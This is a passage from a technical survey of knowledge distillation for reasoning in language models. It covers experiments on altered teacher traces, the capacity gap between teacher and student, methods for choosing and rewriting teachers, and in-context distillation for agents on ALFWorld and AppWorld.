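A larger student can learn from far fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's traces and raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%, or from five problems out of 30 to 17. Its score also rose by 6.0 points on MATH-500, 17.5 on AMC 2023 (an easier competition), 12.7 on OlympiadBench and 8.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

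Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, here less than 5% of the model's size, gave similar results. Ordinary fine-tuning on only 7,000 traces from QwQ closed 92% of the gap between the student and QwQ on OlympiadBench and 84% on LiveCodeBench. But QwQ has the same number of weights as the student, so these results are weak evidence about learning from a much larger model.

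The researchers then altered the traces to find out which parts the student needed. They took 4,618 of QwQ's correct mathematical traces, changed them in different ways and trained the same student on each version. Some changes affected the content of the steps, such as replacing digits with random ones or removing phrases like "wait". To change the structure, the researchers had another model split the traces into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the clean solution after the reasoning unchanged.

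| Traces used for training | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces ending in wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Reasoning keywords removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7 | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
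| All steps deleted, solution kept | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Training on unaltered traces raised the student's average by about 12 points. Traces with wrong answers still added nine points, but fully shuffled traces added two. Small differences between rows mean little, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The published average for the untrained student is 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.

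The way imitation works suggests an explanation for the digits. If someone randomises 70% of them, a tenth of the replacements are right by luck, so the correct digit still appears in 37% of cases:

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

Because the errors are scattered, each wrong digit appears in only 7% of cases, and the correct digit remains the best prediction. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student can learn nothing from them, which fits the collapse to 2.7. Wrong final answers may do little harm for a similar reason, because many of the steps before them can still be sound.

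Shuffling, by contrast, consistently teaches the student that a step need not follow from the one before. More than 92% of the answers from students trained on shuffled traces began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Some referred to calculations that appeared nowhere. The student could already do arithmetic and write a sensible single step, so damaged arithmetic in the traces did little harm. But before training it almost never stopped to check its work or try another approach, and it learns when to do so from the order of the steps.

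Li and colleagues' subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates this result. The student trained on traces with fully random digits could hardly solve anything, so content matters once too little of it is left. Two of the structural changes also altered the content, since deletion shortened the traces and replacement added irrelevant mathematics. Shuffling is the cleanest test because it keeps all the content. The result also depends on what the student already knows. Wrong steps would presumably do more harm to a student that didn't know the mathematics, but nobody tested this.

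### A new ability or an old one put to use?

If training fails when the steps are out of order but barely suffers when the numbers are wrong, perhaps the student isn't learning mathematics from the solutions. Li and colleagues found some support for this. One answer from a fine-tuned student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same student before fine-tuning, when an answer key was used to pick the best. Students that gained little from extra samples also gained little from fine-tuning on the traces. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved less than 10% of OlympiadBench with eight samples, and fine-tuning barely helped it.

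This suggests that the traces bring out abilities the student already had. Training is still useful in practice, because the student no longer needs the answer key. Its answers also get much longer. On the AIME, the average rose from 825 tokens to 15,902 after training on QwQ's traces. A long answer can contain several attempts at a problem, but pass@k counts it as one.

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare a base model of seven billion weights with two models built from it, one by reinforcement learning and one by distillation from R1. The reinforcement-trained model did better on a single try, but the base model overtook it as the number of tries grew. The same happened in other model families and on programming tests, where lucky guesses are very unlikely. DeepSeek's distilled model, however, stayed above the base model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement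 learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while distillation adds new patterns of reasoning.

Their curves show that the student could solve more problems within the tries allowed, but not why, since R1's 800,000 samples contained both new mathematics and new habits. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues tried to separate the two with the experiment described earlier, in which a student trained only on questions it could already solve gained accuracy but no coverage. That student also did worse on hard questions. Of the 18 questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 tries, the student never solved seven after training, while DeepSeek's student failed on only two. Some of this is luck, because a question with a success rate of one in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in another 256 tries.

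In a clearer experiment, the same group trained a base model on correct answers it had written itself, and its score on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on correct answers from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning, it reached 74.2%, almost the same as the copy's 74.8%. With 256 tries, the base model and the copy could each solve about 97% of the problems. A student can therefore gain nearly 12 points from a teacher that, given many tries, solves no more problems than the student does.

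It is harder to show that a model has gained a new ability. If the base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%, so a problem that looks impossible for it may just be very hard. The conclusion about reinforcement learning also isn't settled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve.

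*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adjusted a base model's internal activity at selected tokens to trigger particular kinds of reasoning step. For models trained by reinforcement learning, adjustments at 5 to 12% of tokens recovered more of the difference between the base and trained models than they did for distilled models. The researchers infer that distillation taught mechanisms the base models lacked. The method recovered more for large distilled models than for small ones, perhaps because the large base models already had more of what the traces taught.

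*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) suggests the opposite. It identified neurons that mattered for reasoning in an ordinary Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Strengthening the same neurons in DeepSeek's distilled student also improved its reasoning, so the student still relied on the old mechanisms. This doesn't rule out that it learned new ones as well.

Much of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of students. A 32-billion-parameter model that improves after a few thousand traces from a teacher its own size is probably using abilities it already had. DeepSeek's smaller students were trained on 800,000 samples from a far larger teacher, and the case that they gained new abilities is stronger. To test this, researchers would need to train one student on increasing amounts of the same data and measure pass@k each time.

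### What the weights keep

In November 2026 Kim, Jung and colleagues examined what traces leave behind in a student's weights. They blended the weights $\theta_R$ of a model that reasons at length with the weights $\theta_I$ of one that answers briefly:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gave a series of teachers whose solutions got shorter and shorter, and above some value of $\lambda$ the teachers stopped writing a separate thinking passage. The researchers used three such series and three students with 0.5 to 1 billion weights each. Within a series, every teacher's solutions covered the same problems, which numbered between 1,015 and 2,261 depending on the series. Training used LoRA, which here limited the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix to 16 directions.

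Students of teachers that still wrote a thinking passage shared five to eight of those directions. Once the teacher had stopped, the shared part largely disappeared from the students' updates. To test what these directions did, the researchers removed them. If the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, the edited change is

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta W$$

After this edit, phrases such as "wait" fell to about 4% of their previous frequency, and the average answer shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075. Removing other directions usually left at least half of those phrases. But random cuts through the whole update sometimes worked nearly as well, so for most of the students there is only weak evidence that the behaviour depends on these particular directions.

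On 200 problems from MATH-500, the students' average accuracy fell from 26.9% before training to 13.9% after training on the longest traces. Removing the shared directions brought it back up to 24.7%. The students had picked up the manner of a reasoning model, which made them less accurate. Many answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Gudibande and colleagues saw much the same in models trained to imitate ChatGPT, though those models picked up an authoritative tone rather than hesitation.

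The researchers also added the shared directions to students trained on short answers. At double strength, the students wrote like reasoning models but rarely finished, completing 13.5% of answers in one series and 0.1% in the other two. Their hosts had completed 83 to 95%. The directions seem to make the students write out their reasoning without giving them the ability to finish it.

Since no student gained from the long traces, the study can't show where a gain in reasoning would be stored. Its students were also tiny, and such models often do badly with long traces, so the
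 teacher has to be chosen to suit them. Repeating the same edits with DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, whose scores did rise, would give better evidence on the dispute.

### Teaching the strategy instead of the solution

If much of a trace is specific to one problem, it might be better to teach only the general approach. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed having R1 condense each of its solutions into a short description of the type of problem, the technique and the main steps, without calculations or the answer. R1 writes five versions of each description, and a scoring prompt is used to select the best.

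The student then attempts each problem eight times alone and four times with the strategy in its prompt. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts among the first eight. If any guided attempt succeeds, the trainer picks the one that the student would have been most likely to write without help. The training then brings the student's unguided predictions closer to its guided ones, by reducing the following divergence at each token, where $s$ is the strategy:

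$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\big)$$

The divergence is close to zero where the strategy makes no difference to the next word, so the student learns almost nothing there. It is larger where the strategy changes the student's choice, for instance toward finding a common denominator. The method skips tokens where the divergence is extremely large, because they destabilise training. Ordinary imitation would train on every word of the solution. The method also gives more weight to problems where the strategy helps most. On one equation with fractions, the student failed all eight attempts alone but succeeded in two of four guided attempts, which is enough for the maximum weight.

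| Training | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 42.2 | 20.4 |
| Imitation of R1's traces | 22.2 | 42.7 | 22.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 49.9 | 25.2 |
| Strategy-guided training | 29.9 | 52.1 | 27.6 |

The figures are averages over four mathematics tests. Strategy-guided training beats imitation by 9.4 points for the larger Qwen model, but it includes reinforcement learning, so the fairer comparison is with the third row, where the advantage is 2.2 points. When the researchers kept the strategies but had the student imitate its successful guided attempts word for word, it scored 49.3, slightly below reinforcement learning without strategies. The benefit therefore seems to depend on training only where the strategy changes the prediction.

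The method still relies on full traces. Before the strategies were introduced, every student was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on R1's solutions to about a third of the problems, to give it a basic ability to reason at length. The larger Qwen model also gained more than the smaller one, 9.9 points compared with 6.7, and Shi and colleagues suspect that very weak models would gain little from a strategy they can't carry out.

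## Is the strongest teacher the best one?

A student may learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one, even though the much stronger teacher solves more problems and makes fewer mistakes. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The finding predates work on reasoning traces and also appears in pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that enlarging the teacher or training it for longer can make the student worse. For reasoning traces, two groups ran almost the same experiment and gave different advice.

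### Long traces, short traces and two sizes of teacher

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared teachers in two pairs. The first pair was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that wrote long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size that wrote short ones. The second pair was two ordinary Qwen2.5 assistants, one with 72 billion weights and the other with 3 billion. For each pair, the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, so the students trained on the same problems with different solutions. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

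| Student (billions of weights) | Long traces | Short traces | Difference | Large teacher | Small teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
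| Qwen2.5, 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

Long traces start to work better than short ones at about 7 billion weights in the Qwen family, and somewhere between 3 and 8 billion in the Llama family. The exact crossing point is uncertain because most of the 1.7-point lead at 7 billion comes from the AIME, where two extra correct answers out of 30 add 6.7 points to that test and 1.3 to the average. The result for very small students is much more certain. On MATH's 5,000 test problems, the 1.5-billion student scored 52.3% after training on short traces and 41.6% after training on long ones.

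The size of the teacher mattered less. Only three students did better with the small teacher, and five questions on the 40-question AMC account for 2.5 points of the smallest Qwen model's 3.5-point difference. When the researchers repeated the comparison with pairs of Gemma and Llama teachers, no student with 1.5 billion weights or fewer lost more than 1.9 points by learning from the larger model.

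### Why small students struggle

Li, Yue and colleagues think a small model learns best from text close to what it would write anyway. They also suspect that small students lack the mathematics needed to follow a strong teacher, because a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general one did. Base models had more trouble than instruction-trained models. To see what training had changed in a 3-billion-parameter student, the researchers checked how highly the original student would have ranked each token the trained one wrote. The tokens whose ranks had changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

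Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, offer a more mechanical explanation, which is that longer answers give a weak model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a student makes an uncorrected mistake on 1% of its steps. It gets through 20 steps without one 82% of the time, but through 120 steps only 30% of the time:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$$

A good reasoner recovers some of that loss by catching its mistakes, but a student that has learned the phrases of checking without the skill doesn't. After training on 8,000 of R1's traces, Qwen students appeared to reconsider their work in about 75% of answers, up from under 5%. On simple arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, the 7-billion-parameter student's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%.

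The same study shows that the amount of data matters. Every model family got worse after 8,000 traces, including a 14-billion Qwen model that fell from 50% to 45% on three mathematics tests. With 16,000 traces that model had passed its starting score, and with 32,000 it reached 66%. The 1.5-billion model needed 32,000 just to get ahead of where it began. The 0.5-billion model never did, and after 220,000 traces it scored 11%, compared with 14% before training. Li, Yue and colleagues had fewer than 7,500 traces, so their crossing point probably applies only to small collections. (Each run in *Through the Valley* made 3,000 to 4,000 updates, with bigger batches for bigger collections, so steadier updates may explain part of the recovery.)

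### Mix Distillation

If long traces are too hard and short ones teach too little, a trainer could combine them. Li, Yue and colleagues call this Mix Distillation. They use one long trace for every four short ones, or one solution from the large teacher for every four from the small one. The easier examples are meant to keep the data close to how the student already writes, while the harder ones show it how to try an alternative.

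The 3-billion Qwen student averaged 45.9 after training on the mixture of long and short traces, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short ones. Mixing the two sizes of teacher gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 for each size alone. The student's answers averaged 1,249 tokens after the first mixture, 3,385 after long traces and 576 after short ones. A difference in the training settings explains at least some of these results.

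### Adding the starting scores

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments, included the students' scores before training, and found that training had usually made the students worse. The first of their three criticisms is that the original experiments left these scores out. Without them, a student that appears to do better with short traces may only have been harmed less by them.

The results for Mix Distillation can mislead because the code for the mixtures used batches ten times as large as the code for ordinary imitation, so students trained on mixtures received a tenth as many updates. If training harms a student, fewer updates do less harm, whatever the data. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the large teacher's solutions alone, using the larger batches, and it matched or beat the student trained on the mixture of teachers. They didn't test the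 3-billion-parameter student or the mixture of trace lengths this way, so Mix Distillation may still have some effect in those cases. They don't settle why training hurt, but one possible cause is too many updates to an already well-tuned model.

Their second criticism concerns the filter, which kept only the problems that both teachers solved, 4,539 of the 7,500 in the comparison of teacher sizes. A stronger teacher is useful partly because it solves problems the weaker one can't, and the filter discards those solutions, though anyone who had paid for them would keep them.

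Third, some students were larger than their teachers. People distil mainly to get a cheaper model, so they have little reason to train a 32-billion-parameter model on the answers of a 3-billion-parameter one, and the poor results are unsurprising. This criticism doesn't count against the capacity gap itself, though. If we drop those rows from the table, along with the 3-billion-parameter student trained on its own answers, both remaining Qwen students did better with the small teacher.

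### Fifteen tasks with room to improve

For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which distillation would be worth doing. They started with BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles include closing brackets in the right order, sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects through a series of swaps. They kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, with a few examples in the prompt. Each student had 0.5 to 7 billion weights, always fewer than its teacher, and trained on every solution its teacher got right. Most tasks had 150 training examples and 100 test questions.

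Averaging their scores over the 15 tasks gives the table below. The starting scores cover all the examples, the others only the test questions.

| Student (billions of weights) | Before | 14-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5 | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
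| 7 | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Distillation added at least 11 points on average with every teacher, while choosing one teacher in a pair over the other never made a difference of more than 4.5 points. The smallest student learned more from the smaller teacher, but students with 1.5 billion weights or more did about two points better with the larger one. Long traces were slightly better than short ones for students of every size.

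The pattern is less consistent on individual tasks. Kajitsuka and colleagues excluded tasks on which distillation didn't reliably help, leaving 11 for comparing teacher sizes and 10 for comparing trace lengths. They counted a capacity-gap effect wherever the less capable teacher gave better results for the smallest students and its lead shrank or reversed for larger ones. They found it on eight of the 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only two of the 10 when they differed in trace length. In one clear case, a puzzle about when someone could have visited a place, the smallest student scored 78% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher and 62% with the 72-billion one, while the 7-billion student got nearly everything right with either.

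These counts are weak evidence because most of them rest on one training run and about 100 test questions. Two equally good students that each get about half the questions right will typically differ by about seven points by chance. If each of 11 tasks had an even chance of showing the pattern, eight or more would show it about one time in nine. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no lasting capacity gap, but those four did not include any of the eight tasks that had shown the pattern. The 4.4-point difference for the smallest student is somewhat stronger evidence because it is based on nearly 1,460 questions.

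### How both papers can be right

Kajitsuka and colleagues also ran their 15 tasks with the old filter. When students trained on each teacher's full set of correct solutions, those taught by the 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 68.0 and those taught by the 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.5. When the training set included only problems both teachers had solved, the larger teacher's students averaged 64.3 and the smaller teacher's 65.7. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the larger teacher's solutions are slightly harder to learn from but more numerous.

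This is clearer on the bracket puzzle, where the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49 of the training examples and the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 14% with the smaller teacher's solutions and 49% with the larger teacher's. When both sets were limited to the 44 examples that both teachers had solved, the student scored 12% with either set.

So the filter suits the question Li, Yue and colleagues asked, whether a strong teacher's solution to a given problem is harder for a small student to learn from. But someone choosing a teacher wants to know which model will produce the better student overall, and that also depends on how many problems each teacher solves.

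The disagreement about long traces may also arise because training on them lengthens answers more on some tasks than on others. On BIG-Bench Hard, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on QwQ's traces wrote about 450 tokens per answer, less than twice as many as one trained on short traces. On mathematics, the same kind of training had made answers nearly six times as long. If length is what hurts small students, BIG-Bench Hard is a poor test of that harm.

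### When every teacher is strong

The number of correct solutions can't fully explain why some teachers are better, because teachers that supply the same number still produce very different students. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each teacher's answers, repeating everything three times. The teachers scored between 71% and 92% on four mathematics tests. Their scores barely predicted how well the students did, with an average rank correlation of 0.23, and their sizes didn't predict it at all.

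A Qwen student with 3 billion weights scored 34.2% after learning from an 8-billion-weight teacher from a later Qwen generation, but 29.6% after learning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The 14-billion-weight student that learned from R1 came within half a point of the best student of that size. OpenAI's two open models scored above 83% themselves but were poor teachers for all five students, perhaps because their style of reasoning was unfamiliar to the students.

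Yang and colleagues propose a way to choose in advance. For each token in a teacher's trace, they find the probability the student would have given it and its rank $r_n$ among all the tokens the student considered. They then divide the ranks, capped at 100, by the student's imitation loss:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_n \min(r_n, 100)}{-\sum_n \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}$$

A lower ratio is better. If the student ranks a token first with a probability of 90%, the ratio for that token is $1/0.105$, or about 9.5, and the student has little to learn from it. A token in 60th place with a probability of 0.1% gives about 8.7 and is probably too strange. One in second place with a probability of 10% gives about 0.9. The method favours tokens like this, which the student wouldn't usually write but still ranks near the top.

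Across the 11 teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' final scores. With 200 traces from each of six teachers, choosing by the ratio identified the best teacher for three of the five students. Nearly all the evidence so far is from mathematics. The loss alone did much worse, because the traces with the lowest loss often teach the student least. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a method that has each teacher restate the problem and favors the teacher whose restatement is most predictable to the student. It warns that applying the same test to the reasoning would discard the unexpected steps that make a strong teacher useful.

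### Rewriting the teacher's solutions

A trainer can keep the strong teacher and edit its solutions instead of looking for a teacher that suits the student. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) started with 30,000 of R1's solutions. They used a language model to find the 8,819 that contained approaches R1 had tried and abandoned, then had a second, smaller model rewrite those.

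They trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning. A rewritten trace received no reward if it still contained an abandoned approach or mentioned that it was a revision. Otherwise, the reward increased with how predictable the wording was to the student and how closely the student's predicted answer matched the one it gave when shown the original trace. The table compares the results with ordinary imitation of R1.

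| Student (billions of weights) | Tests | Before | R1's own traces | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | Other subjects | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | Mathematics | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | Other subjects | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | Mathematics | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | Other subjects | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |

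Rewriting added about 2.4 points in mathematics for each student. For the Qwen student, it also prevented a 14-point fall in other subjects, and both effects held up over three training runs. But the rewriting model started out as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, so it wrote much as the student does. Trained on that assistant's own solutions to the 8,819 problems, the student scored 70.5 in other subjects and 51.5 in mathematics. Familiar wording therefore seems to have prevented most of the fall in other subjects, while the gain in mathematics depended on keeping R1's reasoning.

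Student size may reconcile this with the finding that a 32-billion-weight student gained a great deal from long traces, false starts included. A large student may learn from them when to abandon an approach, while a small one mostly learns to copy wording such as "wait". Luo, Mao and colleagues tested no student above 7 billion weights, so rewriting the traces could well remove something a larger student would use.

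In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) build training examples from the student's own attempts. A teacher model, given the right answer, tidies the correct attempts and repairs the wrong ones. Each version is then shown to a copy of the student that hasn't been fine-tuned, and the version that leads it to assign the highest probability to the right answer becomes the training example. They tested this with a Qwen3 student with 8 billion weights, on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

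On new questions from the same collection, the student's score rose from 34.2% to 58.4%, though training on the answers alone raised it to 56.2%. The reasoning mattered more on a different collection of such questions, where training with it raised the student's score from 51.6% to 68.6%, while answer-only training lowered it to 47.9%. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained on solutions the teacher wrote from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the student's own drafts contributed.

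### Measure the student first

The most useful check before choosing a teacher is to give the student and the candidate teachers the same few examples in their prompts and compare their scores, as Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest. Distillation was unreliable on three puzzles where the average gap was between 20 and 30 points. On one, which involved counting objects, the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher. The gap was also below 30 points on every mathematics test where training had done harm. A 30-point gap is only a rough threshold, and some tasks above it didn't benefit either, so the trained student still needs to be compared with the original.

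If distillation helps, the clearly better teacher is the sensible default. On the two puzzles where the choice of teacher mattered most, the better teacher supplied at least 1.3 times as many correct solutions. If the candidates are closer than that, a trial with a few hundred traces from each is a better guide than their benchmark scores. For a student with fewer than about a billion weights, the trial should include a smaller teacher. This advice is for students trained to copy a teacher's text, and it may not apply when the student writes the attempts itself.

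## How much can a student gain from a teacher's examples in its prompt?

A teacher's solutions can also help a student without further training, if the right ones are in its prompt when it needs them. A prompt has room for only a few, so the choice matters a lot. *Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a program to pick new examples at every step of a task. On one test, a student that had been 71 points behind its teacher came within two points of it.

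### Retrieving the teacher's steps

In the main experiments, the student was GPT-4.1-mini and the teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both worked as agents, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The two tests were ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and AppWorld, in which the agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, contacts and calendars.

The teacher first attempted 500 ALFWorld tasks and 147 AppWorld tasks. The researchers recorded the goal and the teacher's plan for each task, and what the teacher saw, thought and did at each step. A small model then turned each goal, plan and piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The program compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

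$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

For each new task, the program finds the most similar recorded goals and puts the teacher's plans for them in the prompt. The student then writes its own plan. Before each action, the program adds the recorded steps that best match the student's current situation, each with a few neighbouring steps. The student saw six such examples at a time on ALFWorld and three on AppWorld.

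| Student | Test | No examples | With examples | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | ALFWorld | 18 | 87 | 89 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AppWorld | 28 | 55 | 83 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | ALFWorld | 50 | 87 | 89 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | AppWorld | 11 | 32 | 83 | 29% |

ALFWorld had 134 test tasks, so a two-point difference is about three tasks and could easily be chance. But the teacher in this table worked without examples. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same examples of its own earlier work, it scored 94%, and GPT-4.1-mini closed 91% of the gap to that score. The teacher's improvement suggests that the examples contain information about the simulated house, such as which actions work there. Some of the student's gain probably came from this local knowledge, which the teacher had picked up by trying things, rather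 than from the teacher's general ability.

### How many examples does it take?

On ALFWorld, the student scored 75% with one example at each step, 81% with two and 86% with four. It never scored above 88% with more examples, up to ten. A single example closed 80% of the gap. A few lines of example text can hardly teach a model to plan, so I suspect GPT-4.1-mini could already do most of these chores and mainly needed to see how the simulation works. On AppWorld, the student scored 49% with one example and 57% with five, and further examples raised the cost without consistently improving the score.

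The student also needed few recorded runs to choose from. With 100 ALFWorld runs it scored 84%, three points less than with 500. Increasing the collection from 20 runs to 500 cut the student's cost per task from 58% of the teacher's to 43%, because better-matched examples let it finish in fewer steps. Without examples, it took an average of 27 steps per task, many of them wasted. With examples it took 12, the same as the teacher.

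Choosing new examples at every step mainly saves money. When the program chose examples only once, at the start, and left whole runs in the prompt, the student still scored 87% on ALFWorld, but its cost rose to 54% of the teacher's.

### Handing hard steps back to the teacher

Sarukkai and colleagues also tested a system in which the student proposes three actions at every step. If all three agree, the agent carries out the first one; otherwise, the teacher chooses the action. On AppWorld, another model checks whether differently written code does the same thing. This system scored 96% on ALFWorld and 66% on AppWorld, compared with 87% and 55% for the student with examples alone.

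The student reached the higher scores with direct help from the teacher, which chose 4% of the actions on ALFWorld and 22% on AppWorld. The examples also contributed, because the same arrangement without them scored lower, at 63% on ALFWorld and 41% on AppWorld.

The researchers used the costs of this combined system to work out when the recorded runs pay for themselves. An ALFWorld task costs $0.059 with the teacher, so recording 500 runs costs $29.50. The combined system costs $0.024 per task and saves $0.035, which repays the recording after

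$$\frac{29.50}{0.059 - 0.024} \approx 843 \text{ tasks}$$

The student on its own costs slightly more, $0.026, because it takes more steps, and would need about 894 tasks.

The same calculation can mislead if the student is much worse than the teacher. On AppWorld, a task costs about 59 cents with the teacher and 9 cents with the student alone, so the 147 recorded runs pay for themselves after about 173 tasks. But the student fails 45% of tasks, while the teacher fails 17%. If the teacher redoes every task the student fails, the average cost rises to about 35 cents per task, and breaking even takes about 370 tasks. This assumes that someone can tell which tasks failed.

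### A skill or a close match?

Sarukkai and colleagues looked at 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher solved but the student failed, even with examples in its prompt. They had Gemini 3 Flash find the step that made the difference in each task and compare it with the examples the student had at that point. Gemini traced 48 of the failures to the examples. In 33 of these, none of the examples contained the operation the student needed. Gemini found only one case in which the student had seen the right behaviour and not applied it.

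One task was to remove songs from a Spotify queue. The teacher deleted them from back to front so the positions of the remaining songs didn't shift. The student's three examples showed how to fetch a queue but not how to delete anything from it, and the student failed.

This looks more like following a closely matching example than applying a general skill. But the researchers didn't run the same analysis on the tasks the student solved, so we don't know how often it succeeded without one. They also asked Gemini what the examples "fail to teach", which could have led it to answer that something was missing.

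*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct test, using science problems that require a formula. When the examples in the prompt worked through the same kind of problem with the same formula, models got between 98.6% and 99.7% right, since they only had to repeat the procedure with new numbers. When all ten examples instead came from related problems in the same field that needed other formulas, the models scored lower than with no examples at all. The examples made the models worse at recalling formulas they could recall without them.

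Examples that closely matched the problems also worked best in a small experiment in theoretical physics. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026), a model solved five of nine problems with ten worked examples in its prompt, and five again with three examples chosen for breadth. It did best with three examples tailored to the problems, and worst with an abstract recipe for the method. The researchers wrote the tailored examples after seeing where the model failed, which gave those examples an advantage.

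A close match is enough for many users. Sarukkai and colleagues chose tests whose tasks share a structure because companies mostly use agents for routine work. They recommend recording as wide a range of operations as possible, which makes sense if the student can rarely perform an operation that the examples don't show.

### When examples make the student worse

An example does harm most simply when the student copies its answer. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model with two billion weights that labels images. After seeing one labelled example, the model gave that example's label to 83% of the new images, and its accuracy fell to 43%. It called an obvious square a circle because the last example had been a circle. Adding more examples only partly fixed the problem.

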